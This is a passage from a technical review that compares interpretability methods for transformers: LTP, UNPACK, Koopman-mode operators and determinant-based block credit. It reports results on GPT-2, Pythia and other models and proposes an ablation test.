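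The rankings also depend on the proportion of the target sent through each branch. In the paper's tests on factual prompts, token rankings were best when 50% to 70% went through the values and value branches, while component rankings were best at about 20%. The even split is a compromise between these results. The computation alone doesn't determine which proportion to use, so the choice of decomposition here effectively depends on an intervention test.

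LTP's main advantage is speed. On reading-comprehension prompts, it took 129 seconds, while activation patching and DePass, Hong and colleagues' method, each took about an hour and a half. On short factual prompts, LTP took 5 seconds and the other two took 15 each. DePass needs more computation as the number of components grows because it carries each one forward separately.

### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues also work backward from the answer, with a method named UNPACK. They make two assumptions about transformers. One is that a component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream. The other is that attention heads and MLPs both compute a weighted sum of stored vectors,

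$$\sum_i \phi(S)_i\,U_i ,$$

where the scores $S$ determine how much of each vector $U_i$ the component uses. In a head, there is one term per word, $\phi$ is the softmax, and the $U_i$ are values. In an MLP, there is one term per neuron, $\phi$ is the activation function, and the $U_i$ are fixed weights. UNPACK holds $\phi(S)$ at its values for the current input.

Each component's initial credit is the amount it writes directly to the answer's logit, measured relative to the average word in the vocabulary. UNPACK divides this credit among the component's terms according to how far each pushed the output in the relevant direction. It then passes each term's credit to the earlier components that produced its score $S_i$, in proportion to what each one added. For example, if a neuron has a credit of 6 and three earlier components add 3, 2 and $-1$ to its score of 4, they receive credits of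 4.5, 3 and $-1.5$. The procedure continues until the credit reaches the input tokens.

UNPACK divides a head's credit equally among the components that shaped its queries, those that shaped its keys, and those that shaped its values. This gives components credit for directing attention, which Golden's method leaves out. But the two assumptions don't require an equal split. Chen and colleagues vary other settings in their sensitivity tests but not this one, although the LTP results suggest that such proportions can change the ranking.

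The method also needs protection against cancellation. If two components add 3 and $-2.9$ to a score, their sum is 0.1 and their shares are 30 and $-29$ times the credit. UNPACK therefore sets a floor on the divisor of 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example it divides by 4.72, and the shares become 0.64 and $-0.61$. The floor keeps the scores from becoming extreme, but the two shares add up to only 0.02, so nearly all of the credit disappears. Even in the milder example above, the rule divides by 4.8 rather than 4, so the three components get 5 of the original 6. On 15 short prompts, token rankings were no better than chance without a floor, and they worked about equally well for every floor between 0.2 and 2 times the sum of the absolute values.

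Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of test. In the first, they checked whether a linear measure of how strongly a component feeds into later ones predicts the damage from cutting those connections. For attention, they computed how much the component adds to each word's attention score and took the standard deviation over the words. A component that adds 5 to every word's score gets 0, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. For MLPs, they used the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs.

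They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. They did this in five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The average rank correlation within a layer ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and from 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

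These strong correlations with real interventions don't validate UNPACK's credit scores, because the connection strengths come directly from the residual stream, before the method divides any credit backward. Neither the thirds nor the floor affects them. The researchers also tested only five components per layer and chose them to span the range of strengths, which makes their order easier to predict than if their strengths were similar.

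The second test does use the backward division. It compares UNPACK's results with the connections that Wang and colleagues found by path patching in GPT-2 small on the names task. These connections involve the heads that copy a name, the heads that suppress the repeated name, and heads that detect the repetition. Induction heads, which look for what followed an earlier occurrence of a word, help detect it. Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at one head of each known connection and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received. The main ranking leaves out layer 0, the first layer.

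| Known connection | Branch | Median rank | Found in | Median rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing heads to copying heads | Query | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Duplicate-detecting heads to suppressing heads | Value | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction heads to suppressing heads | Value | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Heads reading the previous word to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% | 7 |

UNPACK often identified the right branch as well as the right heads. The suppressing heads ranked first among the components that shaped the copying heads' queries, but tenth among those that shaped their keys. This supports the backward credit better than the knockouts do, because the researchers had an independent account of how the model works.

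They repeated the test on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Without layer 0, the best-placed component in each known group had a median rank between 2 and 3.5. This standard is lenient because only one member of each group has to rank well. The six heads known to feed one of the MLPs had median ranks from 2 to 31. UNPACK can therefore help researchers find a promising place to intervene, but they still need interventions to identify the whole group.

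In the third test, Chen and colleagues set the embeddings of input tokens to zero in 300 sentences, once starting with the most relevant tokens and once with the least relevant, and measured the difference between the two probability curves. The difference was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for Information Flow Routes (an earlier method that traces the sizes of vectors back through the network), 0.066 for AttnLRP (a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers) and almost zero for a random ranking.

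Results of this kind depend heavily on the setup. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* also tests token rankings by zeroing embeddings, but with a different model and measure. On its factual prompts, Information Flow Routes did worse than a random ranking. Results also depend on the quantity being explained. Chen and colleagues found that AttnLRP ranked tokens in the right direction on 99% of sentences in GPT-2 small when applied to the logit minus the vocabulary average, but on only 6% when applied to the raw logit. GPT-2's raw logits are around $-100$, and when applied to them, AttnLRP mostly explains this arbitrary offset.

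### Credit that does not depend on the task

Leaving out layer 0 improved most of UNPACK's rankings because components in that layer receive so much credit. When Chen and colleagues traced what feeds the copying heads, the top five layer-0 heads together received 55% of the credit, while the highest-ranked suppressing head, which path patching had shown to be important, received 1.5%.

This credit does not depend on the task. The control prompts had three different names, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to", so the model had nothing to suppress. On these prompts, the five layer-0 heads together had 61% of the credit, while the suppressing head's share fell to 0.6%. Among the components feeding the suppressing heads, one duplicate-detecting head's share fell from 4.4% to 0.2%.

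We could correct for this by subtracting each component's credit on the control prompt from its credit on the original prompt, but UNPACK would then need a matched prompt, as path patching does. Chen and colleagues had no suitable control for the task with years, so they could not separate the two kinds of credit.

The layer-0 heads may still be indispensable, because patching has no effect on a component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if zeroing that component would be disastrous. In the Pythia knockouts, subtracting the input embedding from what the later MLPs receive raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by more than 1,000 at every model size. The credit given to early components may therefore not match the effects of counterfactual ablation but still match those of zero ablation. Anyone claiming that contributions predict causal effects has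 to specify what replaces the component's output.

### Koopman modes against principal components

Fitted operators did worse in a comparable test. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, follow the vector of one token from layer to layer and treat the output of each attention layer as an input $u$ from outside. As in extended DMD, they describe the token's state by a list of functions $\Psi(x)$. The list contains the directions in which the states vary most, known as principal components, and random Fourier features, which are cosines of randomly chosen combinations of the entries. Least squares then gives

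$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell ,$$

with a separate $A$ and $B$ for each layer $\ell$.

The attraction of this approach is that the eigenvalues of $A$ don't depend on the coordinates. If we replace $\Psi$ with $T\Psi$ for some invertible matrix $T$, then $A$ becomes $TAT^{-1}$, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

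The entries change, but the eigenvalues are still 2 and 0.5, so their product, the determinant, also stays the same. This invariance doesn't solve the rescaling problem for block credit, because rescaling a ReLU network changes the coordinates of a block's output without changing those of its input. The invariance is more useful for layers that share a residual stream, because they share its coordinates. It applies only to changes of coordinates for a given list of functions, and a different list can give different eigenvalues.

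Dhor and Chen prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimated eigenvalues converge to definite values as the amount of data grows. In GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, fits to separate halves of the data moved closer together as the data grew. In theory, halving the error takes four times as much data. The largest error in Qwen3 8B fell at about that rate, but halving it in GPT-2 small took about 11 times as much data.

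Stable eigenvalues do not necessarily identify the parts that matter for a task. Dhor and Chen tested this on the names task, using layer 9 of GPT-2 small and 4,096 prompts. They removed the Koopman modes (the eigenvectors of $A$, translated back into the model's coordinates) that they had scored as most important to the answer. They measured how far the correct name's logit fell towards the repeated name's.

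| Directions removed | 8 directions | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Random directions | At most 7% | At most 7% |

The modes clearly capture something the model uses, but principal components capture this behaviour much better, and we can compute them from the activations at one layer without fitting an operator. The modes also did not match any of the known groups of heads. The choice of "important" modes can keep changing even when the eigenvalues have stabilised. When Dhor and Chen repeated the fit on independent samples, the sets of 16 highest-scoring modes had a median agreement of only 0.29.

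Their explanation is that principal components describe how the states vary at one layer, while modes describe what the model carries from one layer to the next. Principal components are always at right angles to each other, but modes usually aren't. In the example above, the second matrix has eigenvectors along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 45 degrees apart, so they can't both be principal components. Dhor and Chen prove that the two sets of directions differ whenever the modes aren't at right angles, and in all three models the modes were far from perpendicular.

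If this explanation is right, the advantage of principal components should shrink when the task is to predict a more distant layer. Dhor and Chen predicted later states from a limited number of directions, and scored each choice of directions on a scale where 0 is the best possible choice and 1 is a random one. Principal components beat the modes by 0.48 when predicting one layer ahead and by 0.12 when predicting nine layers ahead. This supports the explanation, but the experiment does not show a case where the modes do better.

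Using the same operator for every layer, as Kayal and Dashti did, increased the error. In GPT-2 small, the relative error on new data was 0.263 with separate operators and 0.433 with a shared one, an increase of about 65%. The increase was about 28% in Gemma 2 2B and 19% in Qwen3 8B. For anyone who wants to compose fitted operators, fitting a separate matrix for each layer is therefore worthwhile even in a residual stream, where successive states are similar.

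The fitted operators depend on the decision to treat attention as an outside input. The model computes its attention outputs partly from the same token's state, so they aren't really external. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the attention output that the state could predict and refitted the operators, the eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the sampling error. The data don't determine which convention to prefer. Under the original one, attention's contribution enters through $B$, so a score computed from $A$ alone leaves out much of what the attention heads do.

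Dhor and Chen also describe how to represent interventions within their linear model. They have not yet tested whether the results match measured patching effects, and they list this as an open problem.

### The approaches side by side

The four approaches hold different things fixed, which largely explains where each one fails.

| Approach | Held fixed | Range of validity | Cost | Evidence from ablation |
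|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted operators | One matrix per block | Approximate, for inputs like those used in the fit | Many inputs and one regression per block, after which the matrices can be reused | Dhor and Chen's modes beat random directions but lose to principal components |
| Frozen operators | Attention weights, gates and normalisation factors from one input | Exact on that input, and for changes that leave those factors alone | One backward pass for one logit, but more passes for DePass as components are added | UNPACK recovers known connections, but layer-0 credit needs a control prompt |
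| Gradients | Slopes of the later blocks at one input | Small changes | Two forward passes and one backward pass for attribution patching | Attribution patching restores answers much better than plain gradients, but less well than LTP |
| Interventions | The network's weights | The chosen replacement on the chosen inputs | About one forward pass per component | They measure the effect directly, but it depends on the baseline |

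LTP falls between the second and third rows because it freezes some factors and differentiates through others. Its agreement with activation patching is the most direct evidence here that a linear method can predict causal effects, though the comparison covers only the heads of one model on one task.

### A test for block credit

Liang and colleagues did not report such a comparison for the determinant, but one would not be hard to run. The network should have blocks of equal width and residual connections, because zeroing cannot rank the blocks of a plain chain. With residual connections, we can remove what a block adds and let its input pass through unchanged.

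We would run the network on a large sample, record each block's inputs and outputs, and fit a matrix with an intercept to them. This avoids the artificial inputs that come from feeding a block its own output. We would then check the fit on new inputs, since a poor fit would make a bad ranking hard to interpret. Next, we would compute the credits, ablate each block, and compare the ranking by credit with the ranking by ablation effect. Ablating a few dozen blocks takes little computation. Repeating the test with each block's addition replaced by its average instead of zero would show how much the baseline matters.

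The small number of blocks is a more serious limitation. LeNet-5 has seven layers, and a rank correlation over seven items has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.38 for 28 blocks. Testing several networks trained from different starting weights would also help, and would show whether the ranking of blocks is stable.

Block credit should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as the average length of the vector a block adds, since the success of ranking heads by activation size shows how strong such a baseline can be. The reverse of the determinant ranking is also worth testing, because the step from low sensitivity to high credit was an assumption. A third candidate is the absolute value of the determinant's logarithm, because a block that halves one coordinate has a credit of 0.5, lower than the credit of 1 for a block that does nothing, even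 though removing the halving block changes the output.

There is some reason to expect the determinant to do badly. Consider a residual block that reads the first coordinate and adds it to the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block's determinant is 1, the same as if it did nothing, but without the block the second coordinate would be 0. If a block adds only a little to its input, so that its matrix is $I+A$ with small entries in $A$, its determinant is approximately 1 plus the sum of the diagonal entries of $A$, which measure how much each coordinate adds to itself. The credit therefore mostly leaves out information that a block moves from one coordinate to another. The heads in the names task move information this way when they write a signal for later heads to read. An ablation would show whether blocks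 that move a lot of information also happen to change volume.
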